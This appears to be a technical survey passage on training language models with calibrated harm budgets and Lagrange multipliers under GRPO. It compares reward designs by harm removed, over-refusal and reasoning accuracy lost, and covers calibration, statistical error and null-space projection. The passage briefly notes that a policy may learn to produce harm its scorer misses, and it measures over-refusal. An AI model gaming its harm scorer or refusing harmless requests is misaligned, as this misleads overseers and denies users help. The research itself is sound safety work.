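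## Calibrating the harm scorer and watching the multiplier

A constrained run can enforce the wrong harm rate even when the multiplier reaches the gradient, because the algorithm compares the budget with the average score from a classifier or a judge, not with a direct measure of harm. If that average is five points too high or too low, the enforced limit is off by the same amount.

### Ranking and average

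A constrained run uses the harm scorer to compare responses within a GRPO group and to update the multiplier. The comparisons require more harmful responses to get higher scores, while the multiplier update requires the average score to match the share of harmful responses. A scorer can rank responses perfectly and still get the average wrong. For example, if one response in ten is harmful and scores 0.9, while the nine harmless ones score 0.3 each, the average score is 0.36 but the harm rate is 0.10.

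Researchers usually test only how well a harm scorer ranks examples. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video simulator, reports AUROCs of 91% to 97% for its collision predictor. The trained policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101 against a budget of 0.2, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the robot will meet its limit in use.

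Du and colleagues tried several thresholds and settled on 1.495, in the units of their cost model. A threshold like this isn't a rate, so a developer can't tell from it how often the model will respond harmfully and has to tune it by trial and error, like a reward weight.

A scorer is calibrated if, among responses it scores at 30%, about 30% are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measures this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by score:

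$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_m - \bar z_m\bigr|$$

For a harm scorer, $\bar p_m$ is the average score in bin $m$, $\bar z_m$ is the share of its responses that are harmful, and $n_m$ is the number of responses in it. Without the absolute value, the sum is the scorer's *mean bias* $b$, the average score minus the true harm rate. Only $b$ affects the multiplier. A scorer that is five points too high in half the bins and five too low in the other half can have zero mean bias, though this may change when the policy changes and its responses move between bins.

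### Where the multiplier ends up

Ignoring noise, a multiplier that is kept between 0 and a cap can stop moving in only three places. Han derives them by comparing the budget $\varepsilon$ with the average score $h + b$, where $h$ is the true harm rate. The examples use a 10% budget.

| End state | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled between 0 and the cap | $h = \varepsilon - b$ | The scorer overstates harm by 3 points, so the run settles at 7% harm |
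| Switched off at 0 | $h \le \varepsilon - b$ | Harm is 20%, but the scorer understates it by 15 points and reports 5%, so no penalty applies |
| Stuck at the cap | $h \ge \varepsilon - b$ | The scorer overstates harm by 16 points, so the average is at least 16% even with no harm |

In the last case, meeting the budget would require a harm rate of −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier therefore keeps rising however safe the model becomes, and the cap determines the final penalty.

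The bias also changes as the policy improves. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the average of a judge that answers yes or no. Applied to harm, it is

$$h\,q_1 + (1-h)(1-q_0)$$

where $q_1$ is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and $q_0$ is the share of harmless ones that it passes. With $q_1 = 0.90$ and $q_0 = 0.95$, the judge reports 47.5% when true harm is 50%, and 13.5% when it is 10%. The same judge therefore understates harm early in training and overstates it later. A 10% budget would settle at 5.9% true harm. A 4% budget could never be met, because the judge flags 5% of harmless responses.

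A developer who knows the two error rates can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, which solves the formula for $h$, or compare the judge's average with 13.5% instead of 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from responses that both people and the judge have labeled.

Those estimates may not carry over to another policy. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions and computed $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. It was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Mistral Large was judging correctness rather than harm, but a harm scorer's accuracy could also change as the policy changes during training.

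Work on constrained reinforcement learning outside language models has focused on underestimated costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) traces constraint violations to networks that underestimate future cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deliberately uses a high estimate. Overestimating is cautious when the budget limits harm, but when the budget limits needless refusals, it pushes the model to comply more, which can extend to harmful requests.

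### Han's experiment

Han tested all this on Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. The training set had 120 harmful prompts and 200 benign ones that look risky. Training lasted 80 steps, each with four responses to each of eight prompts, and updated only small adapter layers. The base reward depends on the prompt's category:

$$r_0 = \begin{cases} 1 - p_h & \text{on harmful prompts} \\ 0.65\,p_f + 0.35\,(1-p_r) & \text{on benign prompts} \end{cases}$$

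Here $p_h$, $p_r$ and $p_f$ are the scorer's probabilities that the response gives harmful help, refuses, or usefully addresses the request. Harm on harmful prompts and refusals on benign ones each had a 10% budget. After every step, each multiplier changed by half the gap between its budget and a moving average of its score, up to a cap of 10.

The scorer was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model used without further training. It read the text of the request and the response, but not the image. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90, but on benign prompts its average refusal score was 0.18 when only 2% of the responses were refusals. A score 0.08 over the budget should raise the refusal multiplier by about 3.2 in 80 steps. In one run the multiplier reached 2.8 and was still rising, although the model being trained hardly ever refused.

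To correct the scores, Han had a stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, label responses sampled throughout a run without budgets. About 200 labels per question were enough to fit an isotonic map, a step function that replaces each score with an estimated probability and never reverses the order of two scores. On held-out responses, the map reduced the bias to about 0.01. Han applied it only to the penalty and the multiplier update. The base reward kept the raw scores because a step function gives many different responses the same value, which removes some of the differences between responses in a group.

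Han measured harm on 1,037 adversarial prompts and over-refusal on 100 benign ones, again using Qwen3.8-Max as the judge. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Advantage | Budgets | Harm (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Final harm multiplier | Final refusal multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | None | 8.9 | 1.3 | | |
| Each reward normalized first | Uncalibrated | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.10 | 2.42 |
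| Each reward normalized first | Calibrated | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| Undivided | None | 13.1 | 2.3 | | |
| Undivided | Uncalibrated | 11.9 | 1.3 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Undivided | Calibrated | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.48 | 0.01 |

The untrained model responded harmfully to 17.1% of the prompts, so the base reward alone removed nearly half of the harm under standard GRPO. Adding uncalibrated budgets lowered harm by only 1.3 more points, and calibrating them by another 2.8. The calibrated model was safer than the standard GRPO model in every seed. But refusals rose by about three per 100 benign prompts that look risky. The calibrated model refused less than 1% of 300 safe situations from another test.

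The benefit was larger on attacks unlike those in training. On HADES, which hides the harmful intent in images, harm fell from 28.9% with standard GRPO to 23.6% with uncalibrated budgets and 12.8% with calibrated ones. A text-only scorer could still help, because a model that complies usually describes what the image shows.

A system prompt telling the untrained model to decline harmful requests did nearly as well on harm, at 5.0%, but made it refuse 25% of the benign prompts.

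In single runs with undivided advantages, harm was 7.1% when both the refusal and harm scores were calibrated, 8.1% when only the refusal scores were, and 8.7% when only the harm scores were. The harm scorer's bias averaged −0.02 over a whole run but −0.24 early on, so the run average can hide an error that leaves the penalty too weak at the start.

The harm multiplier may not have fully settled by step 80. In the last 20 steps of one calibrated run, the judge labeled 3.2% of responses to harmful prompts as harmful, and the corrected scores were within three points of the labels. The average corrected score was therefore well under the 10% budget, so the multiplier should still have been falling. A longer run might have let harm rise again.

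### Distorting the scores on purpose

To test the three end states, Han switched to Jev, the commercial judge whose probabilities are close to the true rates, and distorted its scores without changing their order. Raising a score to the power 0.3 turns 0.1 into 0.5, and cubing it turns 0.1 into 0.001. Han used the distorted scores only in the penalty and the multiplier update. The reported harm is an average over three seeds, and the multipliers come from one of those seeds.

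| Scores | Harm multiplier | Refusal multiplier | Harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to the power 0.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Unchanged | 1.42 | 0.45 | 7.5 |
| Isotonic map | 1.84 | 0.00 | 5.8 |
| Cubed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.2 |

Each version ended in the same state in all three seeds. Cubing the scores made the constraint inactive, and harm was no lower than the 11.0% measured without budgets. Inflating the scores drove both multipliers to the cap, yet harm ended slightly lower than with unchanged scores. A developer who checked only final harm would have missed this problem, and a different cap could have given a different result.

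### Four forms of the advantage

Han also compared four ways to compute the advantage, each in a single run with the open scorer. The uncalibrated run for standard GRPO is missing.

| Advantage | Harm, no budget (%) | Harm, uncalibrated (%) | Harm, calibrated (%) | KL, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum normalized by group (standard GRPO) | 8.0 | | 10.6 | 0.037 |
| Sum normalized by batch | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 0.032 |
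| Undivided | 13.3 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 0.024 |
| Each reward normalized first | 8.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 0.048 |

With standard GRPO, which cancels the multiplier, a calibrated budget didn't help. Over three seeds, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm averaged 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a budget. The isotonic map may explain the higher harm rate. It is a step function, so it can give the same penalty to responses with different raw scores, and this matters more as the multiplier grows and the penalty makes up more of the reward.

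Normalizing each reward first, the method from Girgis and colleagues, gave the lowest harm, but it also moved the policy about twice as far from the reference model as undivided advantages did. Larger updates may explain part of its lead. Undivided advantages left harm much higher without a budget, which fits that explanation. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each form.

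### Budgets and fixed weights

Tighter budgets produced safer models. The next runs used unmodified Jev scores, undivided advantages and one seed.

| Control on harm | Final harm multiplier | Harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.2 |
| 20% budget | 0.00 | 12.0 |
| 10% budget | 1.42 | 7.6 |
| 5% budget | 3.78 | 6.5 |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 2 | 8.1 |
| Fixed weight of 1.42 | 1.42 | 12.0 |

Under the 20% budget, the multiplier peaked at 0.98 and returned to zero once the run met its limit. Under the 5% budget, the multiplier was still rising when the run ended at step 80, with the average harm score at 9%, still above the limit.

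The fixed weights came from the 10% run, whose multiplier peaked at about 2 and ended at 1.42. Holding the weight at 2 throughout gave a result with no statistically significant difference from the budget's, while holding it at 1.42 did no better than having no budget. Han concludes that only the multiplier's path shows which weight works.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. If a constrained run has converged, its final multiplier should also work as a fixed weight, so the failure at 1.42 suggests that 80 steps weren't enough. The failure could also be due to chance. With the 10% budget, three seeds gave harm of 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%, a spread about as wide as the gap between 7.6% and 12.0%. The significance tests compare two trained models on the same prompts and don't account for differences between training runs.

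The constrained run still reached a working weight without a sweep, but that weight depended on the scorer. With the open scorer, a fixed weight of 2 gave 9.7% harm, compared with 7.1% for calibrated budgets.

The starting multiplier can matter for the same reason. *SafeDojo* used only 20 to 100 policy updates. On one robot task, 38% of attempts succeeded without a collision when the multiplier started at 0.1, compared with 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

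### How far to trust the results

The accuracy of the calibrated rate depends on the accuracy of the labels. Qwen3.8-Max labeled both the responses used to fit the map and the responses used for evaluation. A map fitted to Llama-3.3-70B's labels did almost as well, with 6.6% harm compared with 6.1%. One human annotator labeled 200 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judge flagged 72% of the responses that the annotator considered harmful, and the annotator agreed with 81% of the judge's harmful verdicts.

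A judge with access to the images measured harm at 12.6% for a calibrated model, compared with 7.1% from the text judge. The image judge's score for the uncalibrated model was 20.8%, so calibration still helped, but the calibrated model was above the 10% budget on these prompts. Whether a model meets a 10% budget therefore depends on the labeler.

The study's biggest gap is reasoning. Its system prompt asked for answers under 120 words, so it provides little evidence about models that write thousands of words of working. Han checked general ability with 300 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. Accuracy was 79.0% before training and between 78.0% and 80.7% for the models trained with calibrated budgets on the open scorer. With so few questions, a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed, and MMBench doesn't test hard mathematics or code.

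The only larger model, with 8 billion parameters, already met the harm budget, so the calibrated multiplier correctly stayed at zero. Uncalibrated scores raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. The paper is a preprint, and an AI agent wrote and ran its training and analysis code under human direction.

### Running a calibrated budget

The experiment suggests a procedure that a developer could also use for a reasoning run.

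1. **Label responses.** Run the training briefly without a budget and save responses from the beginning, middle and end. Have people or a strong judge label a few hundred for each question, such as whether a response is harmful. At a true rate of 10%, 200 labels give an estimate within about four points either way. Estimating a 5% rate to within one point takes about 1,800.
2. **Fit the map.** Fit it on half of the labels and compare the corrected average with the true rate on the other half, separately for each stage of training. Use corrected scores for the penalty and the multiplier update, and raw scores in the base reward.
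3. **Predict the end state.** Subtract the remaining bias from the budget. If the result is below any rate the model could reach, the multiplier will climb to its cap. If it is above the current rate, the multiplier will stay at zero.
4. **Log the run.** Record each multiplier and corrected average at every step. Label a fresh sample of responses at intervals, since the policy may learn to produce harm that the scorer misses.

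The labels are necessary because different faults can look the same in the multiplier's log.

| Multiplier | Corrected average | Labeled rate | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady above 0 | At the budget | At the budget | The constraint works | Test the model on new prompts |
| Climbing | Above the budget | Below the budget | The scorer overstates the rate | Refit the map |
| Climbing | Above, not falling | Above the budget | Normalization cancels the multiplier, or whole groups are harmful | Change the advantage, or add safe reference responses |
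| Climbing | Above, but falling | Above, but falling | The run is too short | Keep training |
| At 0 | Below the budget | Above the budget | The scorer understates the rate | Refit the map |
| At 0 | Below the budget | Below the budget | The model already meets the limit | Leave it, or tighten the budget |
| Swinging | Crosses the budget repeatedly | Crosses the budget repeatedly | The multiplier reacts too strongly | Reduce its step size |

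For a reasoning run, the log should also include accuracy on held-out problems. If the harm multiplier rises while accuracy falls, that would suggest the two rewards conflict, and the developer could then decide whether the harm budget is worth the lost accuracy.

### Budgets of zero

The budget should also be above zero. With a budget of zero and no negative costs, the multiplier can never fall, as in RePO. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) trained heating controllers to keep a building within its comfort range at all times. This was impossible because the building sometimes started outside the range and had no cooling, so the multiplier rose to its cap of 100. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found in a simulated driving task that even a small positive tolerance lets the multiplier come back down after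 penalizing the policy too heavily early on.

A medical experiment shows that accurate labels don't fix a badly specified budget. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated consultations from real general-practice records. The model questions a patient, orders tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. Two senior physicians checked which choice was right for each case. The safety cost was 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one, so it had no scorer bias.

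Qwen2.5-7B was trained with standard GRPO and with Constrained GRPO. The constrained run had a safety budget of zero and a multiplier capped at 6.

| Training | Missed referrals (%) | Unnecessary referrals (%) | Correct diagnoses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 21.1 | 40.4 |
| GRPO | 83.6 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Constrained GRPO | 82.1 | 26.1 | 52.2 |

The constrained model still failed to refer 82.1% of the patients who needed a specialist. That is 1.5 percentage points lower than GRPO's rate, a difference of about three of the 201 such patients in the test, which could be chance.

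One problem is that the safety cost counts missed and unnecessary specialist referrals equally. Of the 485 test cases, 284 were suitable for local treatment, so a model that never referred anyone would be wrong 41% of the time. It would do better on this cost than the constrained model, which was wrong 49% of the time. Separate budgets for the two mistakes, like Han's for harm and over-refusal, would prevent one from offsetting the other.

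Raising the cap probably wouldn't have helped much, because at 6 the normalized safety cost already counted six times as much as the normalized task reward. A bigger obstacle may have been that the untrained model referred only about one in ten of the patients who needed referral. In many groups, every attempt would have ended in local treatment, leaving no difference in safety cost for the multiplier to scale.

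## Comparing runs by harm removed and reasoning accuracy lost

Suppose one developer halves a model's harm rate with a gate and loses two points of accuracy, while another halves another model's with a multiplier and loses one point. The multiplier isn't necessarily better, because the two runs may have started from different models, used different prompts or produced different numbers of needless refusals. A fair test uses the same starting model and prompts, and compares accuracy at equal rates of harm and needless refusal.

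### Setting up a fair comparison

Every run should start from the same model and use the same prompts, harm scorer and compute. The compute should include tuning, because a weighted sum may need five runs to find a good weight, while a constrained run may need only one, plus a few hundred labels.

One extra run should use the task reward alone, because comparing the combined run only with the starting model would hide any accuracy lost by adding the safety reward. If a model starts at 60% accuracy and reaches 80% with the task reward alone but 76% with both rewards, the safety tax is four points, even though accuracy rose by 16 points.

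Giving two runs the same total number of prompts does not isolate the effect of the safety reward if only one run includes safety prompts. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) sets up two GRPO runs with 5,000 prompts each, one on a mix of safety and general prompts and the other on general prompts only. The mixed run has fewer general prompts, so it could do worse on general tasks even if the safety reward did no damage. A third run with only the mixed run's general prompts would separate the effect of having fewer general prompts from the effect of the safety reward.

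Each design also needs runs at several weights or budgets, because a single run can't show whether a design is better or just stricter. Suppose a weighted sum produces one model with 10% harm and 76% accuracy and another with 4% harm and 70% accuracy, while a gate produces a model with 8% harm and 75.5% accuracy. On the straight line between the first two, 8% harm corresponds to 74% accuracy, so the gated model is 1.5 points more accurate at equal harm. The developer could reach that point on the line by sending two thirds of conversations to the first model and the rest to the second. If the gated model also refuses many more harmless prompts, the developer has to adjust one of the designs until over-refusal matches too.

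A weight that works on one set of prompts can fail on another. Li and colleagues calculated how much weight an easy reward can have, relative to a hard one, before GRPO moves the policy entirely towards the easy one. When no response can earn both rewards, the limit is 0.67 times the hard reward's weight if 60% of attempts at the hard reward succeed, and 0.88 times if 70% succeed. A ratio of 0.75 would therefore work only on the second kind of prompt. With enough difficult prompts in the mix, no positive weight is low enough for all of them.

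The runs also have to be tested the same way. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, gave Qwen3-8B a safety score of 0.90 on deception prompts when it answered directly and 0.71 when it reasoned first. They also found that a distilled R1 model's final answers were safer than its full responses, so a judge that reads the reasoning will report more harm. Cho and colleagues found that changing the prompt template changed a model's measured harm without further training.

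### An exchange rate for plain GRPO

The simplest summary of a safety run is the accuracy it loses for each point of harm it removes. Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation with plain GRPO as a baseline for Beacon. Average harm on three sets of harmful prompts fell from 52.01% to 12.96%, and average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.68% to 63.33%, so the rate is

$$\frac{67.68-63.33}{52.01-12.96} = \frac{4.35}{39.05} \approx 0.11$$

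Accuracy fell by only about 1.1 points for every ten points of harm removed. But over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 25.6%, or from 1 to 64 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. That is about 6.5 points for every ten points of harm removed, and the accuracy rate does not measure this increase.

The table adds three supervised methods tested on the same model: STAR-1, SafeKey and ThinkSafe, which trains the model on its own safe responses.

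| Training | Harmful responses (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost per point of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.01 | 0.4 | 67.68 | |
| GRPO | 12.96 | 25.6 | 63.33 | 0.11 |
| STAR-1 | 14.12 | 12.0 | 64.51 | 0.08 |
| SafeKey | 25.13 | 8.0 | 62.88 | 0.18 |
| ThinkSafe | 24.92 | 1.6 | 67.57 | 0.00 |

SafeKey and ThinkSafe are the easiest to compare because their harm rates are almost equal. ThinkSafe was 4.7 points more accurate and refused fewer harmless prompts, so it was better on this model however much weight a developer gives to harm. GRPO and STAR-1 are also close in harm, and STAR-1 was more accurate and refused fewer harmless prompts. ThinkSafe and GRPO are harder to compare. ThinkSafe removed more harm per point of accuracy lost, but it left nearly twice as much harm as GRPO, and removing the rest might have reduced accuracy more steeply.

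The rate also changes with the model. On the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, GRPO lost only 0.06 points of accuracy per point of harm removed. On Qwen3-8B, harm fell and accuracy rose, so there was no loss from which to calculate a rate. On Qwen3-4B, average harm rose by about three points, but only because harm on StrongReject rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. Harm fell by 5.7 points on HarmBench and 8.6 on WildJailbreak, so without StrongReject, GRPO would have appeared to make the model safer.

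The choice of reasoning tests also affects the rate. On the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered AIME accuracy by 9.6 points and the other three scores by 2.3 to 3.2 points. AIME accounts for more than half of the average loss, and excluding it reduces the rate from 0.11 to 0.07.

### How large a difference has to be

If a model answers $n$ independent problems once each and gets a share $p$ right, the standard error of its accuracy is

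$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on AIME's 30 problems has a standard error of 8.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for a score of 93% on MATH500's 500 problems. When four tests are averaged, AIME alone contributes an error of about two points, which is as large as many of the accuracy losses that researchers report from safety training.

Chen and colleagues tested each of the 30 reasoning problems eight times, which helps, but usually less than testing 240 different problems once. If a model with 70% accuracy solves the same 21 problems every time, the extra attempts add nothing, and the standard error for a new set of problems is still 8.4 points. If the model has a 70% chance of solving each problem, the standard error falls to 3.0 points. Real models are somewhere between these two cases.

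Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this uncertainty, because both answer the same easy and hard questions. On these particular AIME problems, the difference between the original and GRPO models has a standard error of at most 4.5 points from random variation between attempts. The drop of 9.6 points is just over twice that, so it's probably real for this pair of models.

The developer should therefore count the prompts on which two models differ. Han did this for harm on 1,037 prompts, comparing a model trained with a 10% budget to one trained with a fixed weight of 2. The budgeted model alone gave a harmful response on 21 prompts, and the fixed-weight model alone did on 26. The difference is five prompts, or 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7. Treating the two harm rates as if they came from independent samples would have given a standard error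 of 1.2.

Even with this method, detecting a small accuracy loss requires a large test. If two models disagree on 10% of problems and each attempts every problem once, a developer needs about 4,000 problems for a one-point difference in accuracy to reach two standard errors.

These calculations leave out variation between training runs. Harm in Han's three runs with the same 10% budget had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If two designs both varied this much and each was run three times, the difference in their mean harm would have a standard error of 1.9 points. A two-point gap would then be weak evidence that one design is safer, however many test prompts the developer used.

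### The training method and the data

A loss of accuracy after safety training may have little to do with how the rewards were combined. Jia and colleagues compared supervised training on STAR-1 with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. For reinforcement learning, they used REINFORCE++, which also works without a network that predicts rewards, and scored responses with a general-purpose reward model. They also fine-tuned models on two other safety datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1. Safety below is the share of AIR-Bench prompts, all of them risky requests, that the model refused. Accuracy is the average over GPQA, MATH500 and two years of AIME.

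| Training | R1-Distill-7B refused (%) | R1-Distill-7B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B refused (%) | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 54.5 | 40 | 67.7 |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 25 | 52.7 | 29 | 64.7 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 41 | 50.6 | 43 | 59.9 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 59 | 54.5 | 51 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 66 | 55.9 | 58 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave the most refusals of risky requests and the highest average accuracy on both models. But supervised training on STAR-1 didn't lower average accuracy either. Switching the supervised dataset changed accuracy by up to 3.9 points on the R1 distillation and 8.2 on Qwen3-8B, while replacing supervised training with reinforcement learning added only 1.4 and 0.4 points. The paper gives no standard errors for these scores, and AIME makes up half of the average, so the smaller differences could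 be noise.

Jia and colleagues suggest that supervised training harms reasoning by making the model explore less. They measured how uncertain each model's next-word predictions were after words such as "wait" and "alternatively". On AIME 2024, the uncertainty was 3.12 bits for the original R1 distillation, 2.73 after supervised training and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. However, lower uncertainty didn't come with lower accuracy on that test, where the supervised model scored 46.9% and the original scored 46.3%.

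Some of the safety gain could come from the model refusing more of everything, because AIR-Bench rewards refusals and Jia and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. On Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO and supervised STAR-1 training reached similar harm rates, but GRPO refused twice as many harmless prompts. The reward may explain the different outcomes, since a general reward model can favor useful replies, while a score for safety alone gives no credit for them.

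The starting model can matter as much as the method. Supervised training on STAR-1 raised the R1 distillation's score on AttaQ, another safety test, by 0.39, but that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite was safer to begin with, and Jia and colleagues also suspect it learned less because DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's examples. A design that performs best on one family of models should therefore be tested on another.

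### Keeping safety updates away from general abilities

A developer may also be able to reduce the loss without changing the reward. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict which changes the safety reward can make to the model's weights. Their method, NSPO, first runs the starting model on 1,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and code, and records the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. A layer with weights $W$ turns these inputs into $WK$. If a safety update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

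$$(W+\Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer's output on those examples doesn't change. For instance, if a layer has two inputs and the general examples only ever use the first, safety training can change the weights on the second without affecting them.

The general examples have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so NSPO finds the eigenvectors of $KK^T$ and keeps those with eigenvalues below 0.0005 as the columns of $\hat{U}$. It then multiplies each safety gradient by $\hat{U}\hat{U}^T$, which removes the parts that would noticeably change the layer's output on the general examples. *SAVeR²* removes only the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient.

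On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO lowered the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5%, and MATH accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.1%. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the harmful response rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2% and MATH accuracy from 27.6% to 27.1%. Neither is a reasoning model, and none of the 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal.

An ablation helps separate the effect of the projection from that of the reward. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but lowered their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved more of those abilities but made the models much less safe. NSPO did well on both safety and general abilities without a KL penalty. All three setups used the same reward, so if the KL coefficient varies in a comparison of reward designs, an effect of the penalty could be mistaken for an effect of the design.

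The ablation doesn't show that NSPO beats a well-tuned penalty, because Niu and colleagues tested only one nonzero penalty coefficient. The paper's text gives this coefficient as 0.1, but its table of settings lists 0.001. NSPO's results also depend on its own settings. For example, using more general examples to build $K$ leaves fewer directions for safety training. When the number of examples rose from 512 to 2,048, harmful responses on ALERT, a set of adversarial prompts, rose from 0.56% to 1.21%, while MATH accuracy went from 74.9% to 75.1%.

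A run that also teaches reasoning should project only the safety gradient, because projecting the task gradient would block much of what the model needs to learn. The matrix $K$ would also become outdated as the model changed. NSPO therefore suits a safety stage after reasoning training better than a joint run.

Niu and colleagues' baselines show how much tuning can affect a comparison. They ran Safe RLHF, a Lagrange multiplier method, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the settings from its official code. Harm on HarmBench rose from 13.8% to 32.3%, and MATH accuracy fell from 74.8% to 44.6%. In the original study, Safe RLHF had made Alpaca-7B far less harmful. Qwen started out much safer than Alpaca, so the cost limit may have had little effect while the helpfulness reward pushed the model to comply. Settings chosen for Alpaca may also have been wrong for Qwen. The result is therefore weak evidence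 against Lagrange multipliers in general.

### Harm that changes without a safety reward

Reasoning training can change the harm rate by itself, which is another reason to include a run with only the task reward. Cho and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with answer checks. Averaged over their models and tests, the harm rate fell by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). The results were less uniform on I-BeaverTails, their largest test, which has 1,000 harmful prompts.

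| Starting model | Training | Harm before (%) | Harm after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 38.0 |

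Harm rose in four of the six runs. It fell only for the mathematics model, which started with by far the highest harm rate. Most of the increases are small enough to be noise, but the 32-billion-parameter model's 5.8-point rise is nearly four standard errors. On the four smaller tests, that model's harm rate changed by at most 2.5 points.

Suppose a developer added a safety reward to the 32-billion-parameter run and harm stayed at the starting model's 9.9%. The reward would have prevented the 5.8-point increase seen in the task-only run, but comparing the result only with the starting model would suggest that the reward had no effect.

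Cho and colleagues also compare these runs with supervised reasoning training, which raised harm by 24.8 points on average. But supervised training also improved reasoning more at 32 billion parameters. The supervised model s1.1-32B's AIME score rose from 13.3% to 53.3%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning gained 0.6 points on MATH500 and solved one more AIME problem. Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence for reinforcement learning, because its MATH500 score rose from 64.6% to 78.2% while harm on I-BeaverTails rose by only 2.1 points, about one standard error.

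### Results across designs

The table gives changes from each starting model in percentage points. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Design | Model | Harm | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reward only, GRPO | R1-Distill-8B | −39.1 | +25.2 | −4.4 |
| Safety reward only, Qwen3Guard | Qwen3-4B | −41.0 | +88.7 | −1.3 |
| Routing, TARS | R1-Distill-7B | −24.8 | — | −2.0 |
| Routing with gradient correction, *SAVeR²* | R1-Distill-7B | −45.2 | — | −0.7 |
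| Routing with safe reference responses, Beacon | R1-Distill-8B | −43.8 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Gating, Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward | Qwen3-4B | −38.4 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| Calibrated budgets, Han | Qwen3-VL-2B | −12.3 | — | −1.0 to +1.7 |
| Multiplier, Safe RLHF as rerun by Niu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.4 | — | −17.4 |
| Safety reward only with projection, NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −13.3 | — | +0.6 |

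The harm tests and judges vary from row to row. Accuracy was measured on mathematics for the last two rows, on multiple-choice questions about images for Han's models, and on a mix of reasoning tests for the others. The refusal rates for Qwen3Guard may include refusals of harmful prompts. The last two models started with a harm rate of only 13.8%, so no method could have removed as much harm from them as GRPO removed from the R1 distillation.

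Rows that share a model and tests are easier to compare, but Beacon and *SAVeR²* changed more than the reward. Only the two Qwen3Guard rows differ mainly in the reward. Between those two, the hybrid reward avoided a very large rise in refusals but removed 2.6 points less harm and lost 1.3 points more accuracy.

The table has no row for the weighted sum. Mu and colleagues, who used fitted weights, came closest to testing that design for safety, but they trained chat models and did not reward correct mathematics.

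We found no experiment that runs all four designs on one reasoning model. The nearest comparisons each cover two designs. Jampani and colleagues compared a gate with a weighted sum, but their runs had no mathematics reward. Han and, separately, Girgis and colleagues compared fixed weights with multipliers, but neither study tested harm and hard reasoning together.
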